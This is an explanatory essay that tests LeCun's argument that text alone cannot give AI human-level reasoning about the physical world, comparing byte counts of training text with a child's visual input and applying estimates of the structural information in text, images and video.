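# Can Training on Text Produce Human-Level Reasoning About the Real World? The Bandwidth Argument and the Evidence

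## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a program that learns to predict how a text will continue by training on a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Researchers disagree about whether a model trained on many descriptions of kitchens, quarrels and building sites can judge what will happen in them as well as a person can. Some think it never will, because text carries too little information about physical and social life. Their best-known argument, the bandwidth argument, compares the number of bytes in all public text with the number that reach a small child's brain through the eyes.

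The doubt starts from a mismatch between what language models can explain and what robots can do. A current language model can correctly explain why a dropped glass breaks, including how cracks run through a brittle solid, but robots have struggled with much more ordinary tasks. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) still called opening a door or climbing a set of stairs "deceptively difficult" for them, though it reported that they were getting closer. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta and now runs the startup AMI Labs, thinks the mismatch is deep. He told an audience in April 2026 that today's systems manipulate language well enough to fool people but are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

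But the mismatch has more than one possible cause. The Decoder reports that LeCun blames the lack of capable household robots on the AI's limited intelligence, not on the hardware. The Stanford roboticist Chelsea Finn, quoted by Columbia Engineering, pointed to a shortage of data, since the internet is full of text and nobody has a comparable store of robot data. If Finn is right, clumsy robots are weak evidence about what a model can learn from text.

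### How a language model learns

Developers first cut text into tokens, the units that a model reads and predicts. A token is about three quarters of an English word on average. The model itself is a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which start out random. For each position in the training text, the model receives the tokens so far and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program compares this forecast with the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the loss:

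loss = −ln p(actual next token | preceding tokens)

Suppose the text reads "The glass fell onto the tiles and shattered", and the model has to predict the last word, treated here as one token. If the model gives "shattered" a probability of 0.4, the loss is 0.92. At a probability of 0.8, the loss would be 0.22. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and moves on to the next position. Researchers often report the result as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 2.5 means that the model's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among two and a half equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

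This stage, pretraining, is the first and largest, and it runs over trillions of tokens. Its training objective does not specifically target glass or gravity. If a model learns about them, it does so because the knowledge helps with prediction.

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question well, so developers train it further. In fine-tuning, they use a smaller set of good examples, such as answers that experts have written. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many attempts at a task, a person or a program scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. LeCun and Manyika (2026) point out in *Learning Abstractions* that computers can check programs and mathematical proofs automatically, whereas most other answers need a human judge. Dario Amodei, who heads Claude's developer Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh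 Patel in *We are near the end of the exponential* that reinforcement learning began with mathematics contests, moved on to code and now includes many other tasks.

From here on, text-only training means training on written material, including code, with no images, sound, video or physical action. A multimodal model learns from more than one kind of data. In the common method, as LeCun describes it, developers cut each picture into small squares and turn each square into a list of numbers in the same format as the list that represents a word, so that one network can process both. Developers hope that training on each kind of data will improve how the model handles the other, so that a model that has seen pictures of elephants also reasons better about elephants in text. The blogger alexiglad calls this cross-modal transfer in *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text* and describes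 it as something of an obsession at the leading laboratories.

### Three claims under one slogan

People who say that "text is not enough" may mean any of three things.

- **The text-alone claim:** no amount of text can produce human-level reasoning about the real world.
- **The text-images-and-code claim:** adding images to text and code, and training on the mixture in the way that laboratories now do, will not produce it either.
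- **The efficiency claim:** text would suffice in principle, but learning from it wastes data and computing power that richer data would save.

The text-images-and-code claim is the boldest. If it is true, the text-alone claim is also true, provided the extra data do no harm. The efficiency claim contradicts both.

Deepak Pathak, a Carnegie Mellon professor who co-founded the robotics company Skild AI, argues that training on text alone is not enough for human-level AI. In TheWrap's *This Professor Has a Path Toward Human-Level AI. It Isn’t LLMs*, he says a model could read every physics textbook and still be unable to picture what happens when someone lets go of a ball. He thinks robots should first learn to move and adapt, as animals did, and add language afterward. Heath (2026) likewise reports from an interview at Davos that Pathak sees physical intelligence as the real foundation of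 general intelligence.

LeCun also holds the text-alone claim. He told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that human-level AI will never come "by just training on text", and his main support is the byte count. He holds the text-images-and-code claim as well. In The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he criticizes models that know the world through text "or through images turned into tokens and mixed with text". The byte count doesn't support this second claim, because images and video supply abundant bytes. If a model trained on plenty of them still falls short, a shortage of bytes is not the reason. LeCun instead blames the training objective, arguing that a model that has to predict every pixel of a scene uses its resources on detail that nobody could predict. Joint-embedding prediction (JEPA), the alternative that AMI Labs is developing, trains a model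 to predict an abstract summary of the missing or future input.

Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, doubts the current approach for another reason. *Language Is Not All You Need* (Tenenbaum, 2026) notes that a mouse learns to move its body and handle objects without a massive corpus of data, using a brain about a thousandth the size of a human's. The essay's explanation is that brains start with machinery for modeling the world, while language models start with simple pattern learning and have to get everything else from data. On this view, richer data alone would not close the gap.

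Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, states the efficiency claim clearly in Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a podcast interview from the period of GPT-4. In his view, a very good model could come from language alone, but learning is much easier, and needs less language, when a system can also see things and pick them up. This claim is about sample efficiency, meaning how much a learner gains from a given amount of data. Language models do badly by this measure. In *The Unexpected Power of Large Language Models*, Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, estimated that a child may have heard 100 million words by the age of ten, while GPT-3, a model from 2020, trained on about 500 billion, or 5,000 times as many. Ng concluded that text at this scale makes up for much of what is missing, though the world seen through it remains "impoverished".

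Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, falls somewhere between these camps. He said on the Google DeepMind podcast in December 2025 that language turned out to contain more about the world than perhaps even linguists had imagined. But he also said that much about space, mechanics and the senses, such as motor angles and smells, is hard to put into words, and that people seldom write it down. If he is right, text may be enough for some kinds of real-world reasoning and not for others.

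### What the defenders of scaling defend

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, made the strongest case for text in 2023, when he told Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. He reasoned that people's words come from their thoughts, feelings and circumstances, so a good enough predictor has to infer those. He thought developers could still go "very far" with text only, though he also called multimodal training a fruitful direction. His argument gives a reason to expect better prediction to bring a better grasp of the world, but it does not show that the text people have written is sufficient for a model to predict that well.

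Later that year, Patel (2023) presented the dispute in *Will scaling work?* as a dialogue between an invented believer and an invented skeptic. The believer extends Sutskever's point by arguing that a model must understand the characters' psychology to continue a new short story. The skeptic answers that having a compressed record of what others worked out is different from being able to work things out. Patel gave a 70% probability that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to human-level AI by 2040.

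Sutskever has since changed emphasis. His November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, opens with the line that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". By then, LeCun had begun to count Sutskever as a former believer in the text route. But poor generalization is a problem with how models learn, and it would be as serious in a model trained on video.

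Amodei is the most prominent current defender of scaling. He told Patel that clever techniques matter little compared with computing power, the quantity, quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that keeps working at any scale, and numerical stability. None of these requires the data to be text. Amodei grants that the difference in sample efficiency between humans and models is a real puzzle but guesses that it does not matter. Human brains inherit a great deal from evolution, while models start from random weights, so pretraining may replace part of evolution as well as part of childhood learning. He gave 90% odds that AI would amount to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. His main remaining doubt was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

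Four scholars at the University of California San Diego go further in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They argue that current language models already have general intelligence by any standard that individual humans could meet. They deny that general intelligence requires a body, and their example, according to Johnson's summary for the university, is the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. But Hawking lost the use of his body as an adult, after two decades of seeing and moving about like anyone else. His case shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement. It doesn't show that intelligence can develop without any experience of the world, which is the point in dispute.

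The companies in this debate have a commercial interest in its outcome. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build an alternative to language models, Skild AI sells software for robots, and Anthropic sells language models.

### What would count as human-level

Real-world reasoning here means judging what will happen and what to do in physical, social and practical situations, as opposed to solving formal problems. The standard is an ordinary competent adult. Perfection would be the wrong standard because, as Chen and colleagues insist, no single person knows everything or avoids all mistakes.

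Physical reasoning is reasoning about how objects and bodies behave. LeCun's definition of a world model suggests testing it by asking a model to predict the next state of things from the present state and an action someone might take. The model passes if it does as well as an adult on arrangements it has not met before, such as whether a stack of plates will stay up when someone pulls out the third from the bottom. It need not predict what nobody can. In LeCun's example, anyone can foresee that a pen balanced on a hand will fall, but not in exactly which direction. A stricter test also requires the machine to carry out the action, and LeCun applies it when he compares AI with a ten-year-old or a house cat. OpenAI's definition of general intelligence, by contrast, leaves out physical interaction, according to Columbia Engineering. A system can pass the prediction test but fail the stricter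 one, and much of the public disagreement comes from people using different tests.

Social reasoning is reasoning about other people, which Tenenbaum describes as having models of other agents that include their models of the world. Success would mean predicting what someone with a mistaken belief will do, or noticing that a polite yes means no, and still getting it right when the details of the story change. Passing as human in conversation is weaker evidence of social reasoning. Johnson reports that judges in a 2025 experiment took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans. That measures how well a model imitates a person in a chat, which it could do without being able to predict what a particular person will do next.

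Practical reasoning means carrying a job through with incomplete information and changing the plan when it fails. A model that writes 90% of the lines of code meets what Amodei calls "a very weak criterion", far short of doing 90% of an engineer's tasks from start to finish. Success should therefore mean completing whole jobs to a standard that the person who ordered them would accept. LeCun exempts coding and mathematics from the text-alone claim because manipulating symbols is the substance of the reasoning in those fields. Evidence against LeCun would therefore have to come from success at other work, such as running a warehouse or treating a patient.

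### Why the leading models do not settle it

The best models of 2026 are a poor test of the text-alone claim because they are not text-only. Sandbox Labs AI's *Beyond Language Models* (2025) quotes Hassabis as saying that Google built even the earliest versions of Gemini to be multimodal. Leading models have also been trained by reinforcement learning on large numbers of tasks and repeatedly corrected by human raters, who have spent their lives seeing and handling the things they judge. When such a model reasons well about a stack of plates, its ability could come from the text, the pictures, the reinforcement learning or the raters' corrections. Outsiders can seldom tell which, since companies do not publish their training data in full.

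Failures are just as hard to interpret. Tenenbaum recalls that o1, OpenAI's first model trained specifically to reason, scored among the top 0.1% of American high school students on a hard mathematics contest but could not successfully play tic-tac-toe. A few sentences can describe tic-tac-toe completely, so a lack of sensory data did not cause this failure. The actual cause is unknown, and it may also explain some failures on physical problems.

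Results from leading models still bear on the other two claims. If a multimodal model reaches human level on some kind of physical reasoning, that counts against the text-images-and-code claim for that kind of reasoning but doesn't affect the text-alone claim. If it falls short despite being trained on images, a text-only model built the same way would probably fall short too, but the result doesn't show whether the data or the method is responsible. Failures can't prove that text alone will never be enough, but one success by a model trained on nothing but text would disprove that claim. These limits apply to evidence from benchmark scores, office work and robots.

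Other kinds of evidence avoid the problem. The cleanest is a controlled training run, in which researchers train two models the same way, except that one also gets images or video, and compare them. These experiments are usually much smaller than commercial models, so researchers have to argue that the results also apply at larger scale. Researchers can also use a probe on a model they know was trained only on text. A probe is a simple classifier or regression that tests whether a fact, such as the location of a city, can be read from the model's internal activity. It can show that text conveyed the fact, but showing that the model uses the fact requires a further experiment.

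Byte counts, information theory and the philosophical arguments about grounding (the connection between words and the things they refer to) concern text itself, so they apply regardless of what went into any commercial product. They address what a learner could or could not get from text, but don't show what any real learner does get. People blind from birth come closer to a natural experiment, since they learn much about the visible world from what others say. But they also have touch, hearing, movement and a human brain, all of which a language model lacks.

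## Counting the bytes in text and in a child's vision

LeCun's byte count is short enough to fit on one slide. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, the slides for the April lecture at Brown, sets two totals side by side:

text: 30 trillion tokens × 3 bytes = 90 trillion bytes

child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million nerve fibers × 1 byte per second = 115 trillion bytes

The text comes to 90 terabytes (trillions of bytes) and the child's vision to 115, both close to 10¹⁴ bytes. The text is the amount typically used to pretrain a large language model. Each token takes three bytes to store as a number, however long the word is. The child is four years old and has been awake for about 11 hours a day. Each of the two optic nerves has about a million fibers. LeCun adds that someone reading nine hours a day at 250 words a minute would need 400,000 years to get through the text. He concludes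 at the end of the slide that the child "has seen more data than an LLM".

"More" here means 28% more. Every input is a round number, so it is safer to call the totals equal, as LeCun has also done. *LeCun at RAISE*, French Tech Journal's report on a July 2026 conference in Paris, quotes him as saying that the child has seen "as much training data as the biggest LLMs".

### How a fifty-fold lead disappeared

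The totals used to be far apart. In *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, LeCun (2024) counted 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 20 terabytes. He assumed that each nerve fiber carried 10 bytes a second instead of 1, so the child's total was about 1,150 terabytes, more than 50 times the language model's. He noted that a child would take in more data than the language model in 300 hours of seeing. The figures had changed to the present ones by September 2025, when LeCun (2025) repeated the calculation in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*.

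Part of this change comes from developers now training on about three times as much text. The move from 2 to 3 bytes per token only changes how the text is counted. Two bytes can number only 65,536 different tokens, and many recent models have larger vocabularies. The largest change is the tenfold cut in the rate per fiber, and the slides include no reason for it. At the old rate, the child's total would still be about 13 times the text total.

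Other versions of the calculation use different figures. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes a Newsweek interview in which LeCun put the optic nerve at "about one megabyte per second, give or take". Over 16,000 hours, that rate gives 58 terabytes, which is less than the text total. The Decoder gives a rate of 20 megabytes a second and a total of 10¹⁴ bytes, but 16,000 hours at that rate would come to more than ten times that total.

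If the child had seen 50 times as much data, a shortage of bytes could explain why a text-only model understands less about falling cups. With equal totals, the explanation must be either that the child's bytes contain something text lacks or that the child learns from them better. LeCun's conclusion stayed the same while the ratio between the totals shrank by a factor of 45, which suggests that his conclusion never depended much on the ratio.

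LeCun does have an argument about content. *Model Distillation* (Le, 2025), a data scientist's notes on LeCun's position, records the point that video is more redundant than text, but that "redundancy is precisely what you need for Self-Supervised Learning to work well". In self-supervised learning, as in pretraining, a model predicts some parts of its data from other parts, so it can learn only where the parts are related. In a film of a falling cup, for example, it can predict each new frame from the earlier ones. This argument may well be right, but it does not depend on the child having seen more bytes than the model. Text is also redundant. *On the efficiency of human intelligence*, a 2023 blog post, points out that people write about the same things "day in and day out" and suggests that the repetition helps models learn what matters. It would be more useful to compare the structural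 information in each stream, meaning how much of it a learner can turn into reusable knowledge, which a byte count does not measure.

### What the optic nerve carries

LeCun's revised rate agrees well with laboratory measurements. Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, recorded the signals of nerve cells in guinea pig retinas while showing them films of natural scenes. The films imitated the ways in which an image moves across the eye, such as a jump of the gaze or an object passing by. The researchers showed each film 60 to 100 times, because a nerve cell does not respond in exactly the same way twice, and they wanted to separate signal from noise. They first calculated how varied a cell's output was in total (its entropy, measured in bits). Then they subtracted the variation that remained when the film was the same:

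information rate = total entropy − noise entropy

On average, a cell's total entropy was 91% of the maximum it could carry at its firing rate, made up of 65% noise and 26% information about the scene. That information was between 6 and 13 bits a second, depending on the type of cell. The roughly 100,000 fibers in a guinea pig's optic nerve together carry 875,000 bits a second.

Koch and colleagues estimated, without recording from human eyes, that a human retina, with about a million of these cells, would transmit at roughly the rate of an Ethernet connection. Multiplying their total by ten gives 8.75 million bits a second for one eye and about 2.2 megabytes a second for two, compared with LeCun's figure of 2 megabytes a second. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because this calculation treats each cell as an independent channel, and Koch and colleagues acknowledge that cells partly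 repeat one another's signals.

LeCun's older rate, the 20 megabytes a second he used in 2024, is close to the most that two optic nerves could carry. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate the maximum for one nerve by taking a million fibers, each firing 50 times a second under strong stimulation, and allowing about 2 bits per firing. This gives 100 million bits a second per eye, or 25 megabytes a second for two eyes. The newer figure is the better choice for a child's normal day because it describes roughly what the nerves carry when an animal looks at ordinary scenes.

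*The restless brain*, a review of the brain's spontaneous activity, gives a much lower estimate. It reports that 10 billion bits a second reach the retina, only 1 million leave it, and only 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex that receives input from the eyes. The difference matters because French Tech Journal's account of the Paris talk describes LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes as what reaches the child's visual cortex. At 10,000 bits a second, the cortex would receive 72 gigabytes in four years, less than a thousandth of the text.

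### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister also ask how much information a person can take in and act on. One of their examples is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

A character counts as only 1 bit because English is so predictable that a reader can usually guess much of what comes next. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random letters. People who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded take in information at a similar rate when they study the cube beforehand. A record holder took about 5.5 seconds to take in one of 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, or about 12 bits a second. A champion at memorizing shuffled cards reached 18 bits a second. The rates for reading and recognizing objects are somewhat higher, at 28 to 50, but Zheng and Meister use 10 as the typical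 order of magnitude. They compare it with the roughly one billion bits a second that the senses gather.

The table applies each of these rates to LeCun's 16,000 hours. Rates for the optic nerves cover both eyes.

| Where the count takes place | Bits per second | Four-year total | Compared with 90 TB of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense organs (Zheng and Meister) | 1 billion | 7,200 TB | 80 times as much |
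| Optic nerves at full capacity (Zheng and Meister) | 200 million | 1,440 TB | 16 times as much |
| Optic nerves (LeCun, 2024) | 160 million | 1,150 TB | 13 times as much |
| Optic nerves, scaled up from guinea pigs (Koch and colleagues) | 17.5 million | 126 TB | 1.4 times as much |
| Optic nerves (LeCun, 2026) | 16 million | 115 TB | 1.3 times as much |
| Output of the retina (*The restless brain*) | 1 million | 7.2 TB | about a twelfth |
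| Input layer of the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | 72 GB | less than a thousandth |
| Behavior (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 72 MB | less than a millionth |

The highest total is 100 million times the lowest, and the child's total roughly equals the language model's only when the bytes are counted at the optic nerve. Counting there can be justified because the nerve delivers the brain's input, much as tokens are the model's input. But the retina has already compressed the signal at least tenfold by that point, according to Zheng and Meister, and the brain then discards most of the rest. They put a generous upper limit of about 50 terabytes on what the brain's connections could store, assuming 10¹⁴ connections with 5 bits each. So the child could not have kept all 115 terabytes even if the brain stored only visual data.

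At 10 bits a second, the child would have taken in 72 megabytes, and the language model more than a million times as much. It would then make little sense to argue that text has too few bytes. The question would instead be how children learn so much from so little data, which is the problem of sample efficiency.

It is less clear that 10 bits a second limits what a child learns, because Zheng and Meister measured performance on tasks with a right answer, and a child might learn a good deal from sights it could never report. They answer this objection with experiments in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens' visual circuits adapted to lines within about 20 degrees of vertical, a 40-degree range of orientations instead of the usual 180. Zheng and Meister put the information gained at log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. They argue that learning other statistics of natural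 scenes adds equally little information, since the same statistics hold in every part of the visual field.

The kittens show that exposure to a vast number of images can leave behind very little information, but not that this is true of everything a child learns by looking. A child also learns what thousands of particular things look like and how each behaves when dropped or squeezed, and no single statistic captures all of this. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person absorbing information at the maximum human rate, day and night for 100 years, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. That is a reasonable bound on what people take in deliberately, but it remains a conjecture as a bound on all learning.

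### Compressing the text

The text total is also smaller when measured by information instead of storage. LeCun's 30 trillion tokens are about 20 trillion words, or 100 trillion characters at five per word. At 1 bit per character, that is 12.5 terabytes, about a seventh of the original figure. The child's 115 terabytes would then be about nine times the text total.

But this comparison unfairly favors the child. The figure of 1 bit per character already accounts for the regularities that make English predictable. Koch and colleagues removed the noise from each cell's signal, but not the repetition between neighboring cells or from one minute to the next. A child who spends an hour in the same kitchen receives nearly the same picture thousands of times. A fair comparison would also remove that repetition, and the result could fall on either side of 12.5 terabytes.

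A simpler form of the bandwidth argument, in circulation since at least 2023, compares a single scene in two formats. A written description takes a few kilobytes, while a video takes megabytes and still leaves out smells and memories. The comparison of file sizes is correct, but software can already reduce a camera image to a list of the objects in it, with their positions, their orientations and the places where a robot could grip them. This list is short enough to give to a language model, and for many tasks it is all a robot needs. Most of the video's extra megabytes record textures and lighting. However, the list contains only what its designers thought to include. If they didn't design the software to detect wet plates, the list will not show that a plate is wet and therefore slippery.

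Counts based on the eye's resolution, by contrast, are too high. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* multiplies 576 megapixels by 23 bits of color and two eyes to get 26 billion bits for every second of experience, but acknowledges that the brain perceives only a small fraction of this. Its other calculation, of how fast information would have to reach a child to match the amount in a language model's training text, is more useful. For Llama 65B, a Meta model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and a three-year-old awake for 12 hours a day, the answer was 474,000 bits a second. The same calculation with LeCun's current figures gives 12.5 million, which is 26 times as high. The rate scaled up from guinea pigs, 17.5 million, is only 40% above that. If developers trained on 50% more text, the four-year-old would have received less information than the model, but an eight-year-old would still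 have received more. It is hard to see how a limit on what text can teach could depend on the amount of training text or the age of the child.

### How much text and video is left

The scarcity of text is a better argument for video than the byte count. According to Le's notes, LeCun called text "too scarce a modality", and a developer who has already used all the good text cannot fix a model's weaknesses by adding more.

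Nobody seems to know exactly where that limit lies. In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun described training sets of about 10 trillion tokens as "basically, the entirety of all publicly available texts on the internet". IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), a Chinese news report on an interview clip, gives LeCun's figure for nearly all public text as 20 to 30 trillion tokens. Both estimates match the size of the training sets of their time. The increase seems more likely to come from developers finding more text, or becoming less selective, than from the amount of public writing tripling, so the present limit may move again. Text also exists outside the public internet, and The Next Web reports LeCun's view that much of the most valuable data is private.

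The supply of video is not close to running out. According to LeCun's slides, people upload 16,000 hours of it to YouTube every 30 minutes. That is 280 million hours a year, or about 17,500 times what a four-year-old has seen. At the child's rate of 2 megabytes a second, a year of uploads is more than 20,000 times the volume of the text. Much of it presumably shows people talking to a camera or repeats other videos, but even one percent would be more than 200 times the volume of the text.

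Outsiders don't know how much of this video the leading commercial models have already used. According to LeCun's slides, V-JEPA 2, a 2025 video model that learns by joint-embedding prediction, trained on 1 million hours of video and 1 million images. YouTube receives that much video in about 31 hours, and a four-year-old has seen less than one-sixtieth as much while awake.

V-JEPA 2 is therefore a direct test of whether the amount of visual data is what matters. LeCun credits the V-JEPA models with "some level of common sense", and The Next Web reports that they can detect when something impossible happens on screen. But he says in the same slides that current robots aren't anywhere close to as intelligent as a cat or a ten-year-old. So a model trained with the method LeCun recommends can have far more hours of visual experience than a small child and still understand much less. One possible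 reason is that V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from footage that people chose to film, whereas a child decides where to look and sees what happens after pushing a cup off the table.

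## How much of the data can be learned

A byte count, before or after compression, doesn't show how much a model could learn from text or video. An hour of radio static takes up as many bytes as an hour of speech recorded at the same quality. After compression the static takes up more, because speech shrinks a great deal and static hardly at all. Yet a model would learn nothing from the static, because no part of it helps to predict any other part.

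Shannon entropy, the standard measure of information, also ranks noise highest. It is the average surprise of a source:

entropy = average of log₂(1 / probability of the actual outcome)

If a gray pixel can take any of 256 values with equal probability, it has log₂ 256, or 8, bits of entropy. A pixel in a photograph of clear sky has far less, because the neighboring pixels nearly determine its value. Entropy measures how many bits it takes to send data, which is different from how useful the data is to a learner.

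Entropy also doesn't depend on how much computing a learner can do. A pseudorandom number generator stretches a short secret seed into a long string of digits. An observer with unlimited computing power could try every seed, so to them the string contains no more information than the seed, but to any real learner without the seed, the string looks random.

### Separating structure from noise

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that deals with both problems. They imagine describing a dataset in two parts: a program that predicts the data, and the extra bits needed to recover the exact data from its predictions. A longer program is worth having only if it saves more bits than it costs. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, they pick the program P with the smallest total:

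|P| + average of log₂(1 / P(X))

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, X is the dataset, and P(X) is the probability the program assigns to it. The length of the winning program is the structural information, which Finzi and colleagues call epiplexity. The second term is the random information, which a learner with that much computing power can't predict. For a large collection of recipes, the program would cover spelling, grammar and the order in which cooks do things, while the random information would include each writer's choice of dish.

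Static has almost no structural information, because the best program assigns every value the same probability. The string 01010101... also has almost none, because a tiny program predicts it perfectly. Finzi and colleagues place photographs of animals between these extremes of randomness and predictability. Shuffling the pixels turns the photographs into noise.

Nobody can search through all possible programs, so the researchers train neural networks and estimate the length from the training process. Their simpler method measures the area between the training loss curve and its final level. On static the loss never falls, and on a trivial pattern it falls at once and then stays flat, so both areas are small. A large area means the network kept improving for a long time. Their stricter method trains a student network on data that a teacher network generates, and adds up how far the student's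 predictions differ from the teacher's at each step. The simpler method usually gives an estimate several times larger, but the two mostly agree on which datasets have more structure.

### Three rules for a row of cells

The clearest demonstration uses cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step. Each cell's next color depends only on its current color and the colors of its two neighbors. There are 256 such rules, each identified by a number. Finzi and colleagues trained a network to take a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later.

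Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbor's color. After 48 steps the reversals cancel out, leaving the starting row shifted 48 places to the right. The network learned this quickly, and the data scored low on both structural and random information.

Rule 30 gives each cell its left neighbor's color, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbor is black. The network made no progress, so the data was in effect entirely random for that network. Under rule 54, a cell switches color if at least one neighbor is black and otherwise stays the same. That data also contained random information, but the loss kept falling slowly throughout training, and the structural information was high.

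Rules 30 and 54 take about the same number of words to state, and both completely determine the final row. An observer with enough computing power could apply either rule 48 times and find nothing random in the result. A network that can't do this needs shortcuts. Rule 54 allows some because it produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide in regular ways.

In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues let some networks work out the intermediate rows before giving the final one. Above a certain amount of computing power, these networks did better than those that gave the final row directly, probably because they had learned the rule itself. The rule is a shorter program than a catalog of traveling patterns, so the measured structural information dropped abruptly. Structural information therefore depends on the learner as well as the data. *Self-Play Only Evolves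 When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies this idea to models that generate their own training data, which must be neither too simple nor too hard for the model's current level.

A model can also learn a great deal of structure from a small source. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, but AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned from them by playing against itself until its network of tens of millions of parameters could play at a superhuman level. Finzi and colleagues found something similar when models had to infer hidden causes from their effects. These cases show that the number of bytes in the training data does not set a ceiling on what a model can know, contrary to the bandwidth argument. Computing power is still a limit. Simulating the natural world from the basic laws of physics would take so much computation that Finzi and colleagues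 think no physical learner could do it.

### Web pages, chess games and small pictures

Finzi and colleagues also compared less artificial data, using web pages, chess games from the site Lichess, and small pictures from a collection called CIFAR-5M. They split the text and games into single characters. They converted each picture to grayscale and had the networks predict its 1,024 pixels one at a time, row by row. The networks had between 1 million and 160 million parameters and trained on up to 5 billion characters or pixels. The researchers allowed 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations and used the stricter, teacher-and-student method.

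Web text had the most structural information, followed by chess and then the pictures. The ranking by total information was the reverse. Over 99% of the information in the pictures was random, such as the exact brightness of each pixel, but structure was also a tiny part of the total for text and chess. The ranking by structural information is therefore a more important finding than the percentage.

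However, the same number of tokens can represent very different amounts of experience. Five billion characters are about a billion words, which would take about 23 years to read at 250 words a minute for eight hours a day. Five billion pixels make 4.9 million of these pictures, each about the size of the icon on a browser tab. At one picture a second, a child awake for 11 hours a day would see them all in four months. So although the experiment shows that these networks learned more from a character of text than from a pixel, it doesn't show that a year of reading teaches more than a year of looking.

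### Estimates for a trillion tokens

For larger datasets, Finzi and colleagues relied on scaling laws that other researchers had already fitted to training runs. A scaling law predicts the loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

loss = E + (N₀/N)^α + (D₀/D)^β

E is the loss that remains however large the model and the dataset become. The constants N₀, D₀, α and β differ between kinds of data. With a trillion tokens and 10²⁵ operations (about the compute Meta used to train its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model), language again had the most structural information and images the least. Images scored much higher when another network first compressed them into a limited vocabulary of visual codes. Finzi and colleagues think the codes let the model concentrate on larger, more meaningful features. Video scored below images of the same resolution, probably because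 each frame largely repeats the one before.

If computing power is no obstacle, the N term vanishes, and the area under the loss curve has a simple formula:

S = (β / (1 − β)) × D₀^β × D^(1 − β)

S is the structural information in the dataset and D is its size in tokens. The exponent β describes how quickly the loss falls as data accumulates, and a larger D₀ means the model needs more tokens to reach a given loss. Because D has an exponent below 1, S grows more slowly than the dataset. Doubling the data multiplies S by 2^(1 − β), which is an increase of 64% for language, where β is 0.285, but only 22% for video, where β is 0.718.

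The table applies the formula to a trillion tokens of each kind, using the constants that Finzi and colleagues list.

| Kind of data | β | Structural information (billion bits) | Gain from doubling the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 0.285 | 90 | 64% |
| Images as 32 × 32 codes | 0.560 | 13.9 | 36% |
| Images as 16 × 16 codes | 0.441 | 13.7 | 47% |
| Video as 16 × 16 codes per frame | 0.718 | 7.5 | 22% |
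| Images as 32 × 32 pixels | 0.399 | 5.0 | 52% |
| Images as 16 × 16 pixels | 0.820 | 3.1 | 13% |
| Images as 8 × 8 pixels | 0.566 | 1.3 | 35% |

Among the image settings alone, the totals differ by a factor of ten, and the gain from doubling ranges from 13% to 52%. These figures depend in large part on how the images were divided up.

### How much video would match the text

Since S keeps growing with D, enough video can make up for having less structure per token. A trillion tokens of text contain 12 times as much structure as a trillion tokens of video. To close that gap, the amount of video has to grow by a factor of 12^(1/0.282), or about 6,700. At 256 codes per frame and 25 frames a second, a year of YouTube uploads comes to about 6,500 trillion tokens, which would contain roughly as much structure as a trillion tokens of text.

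Developers now train on about 30 trillion tokens of text, though, and by the formula these contain 11 times as much structure as one trillion. Matching that with video would take nearly 6,000 years of uploads at the present rate. In LeCun's own comparison, a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours would make about 0.37 trillion video tokens, which by the same formula contain 5.7 billion bits of structure. The text would contain about 1,000 billion bits, or 180 times as much.

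These results are too fragile to settle the question. If we use the constants for still images at the same resolution instead of those for video, matching the 30 trillion tokens of text takes about 2,200 trillion image tokens, roughly 17,000 times fewer than with video. Most of that difference comes from one exponent, which was fitted to coarse images and extrapolated far beyond the data used to fit it. A 16 × 16 grid of codes also omits most of what a child can see.

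The area method treats slow improvement as a sign that there is much to learn, but a loss curve can also fall slowly because the network learns inefficiently. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't rigorous, though they expect large gaps between datasets to remain under better estimates. Text's twelvefold lead over video may well be large enough. The gap between video and still images is less than twofold, so it is less certain to remain.

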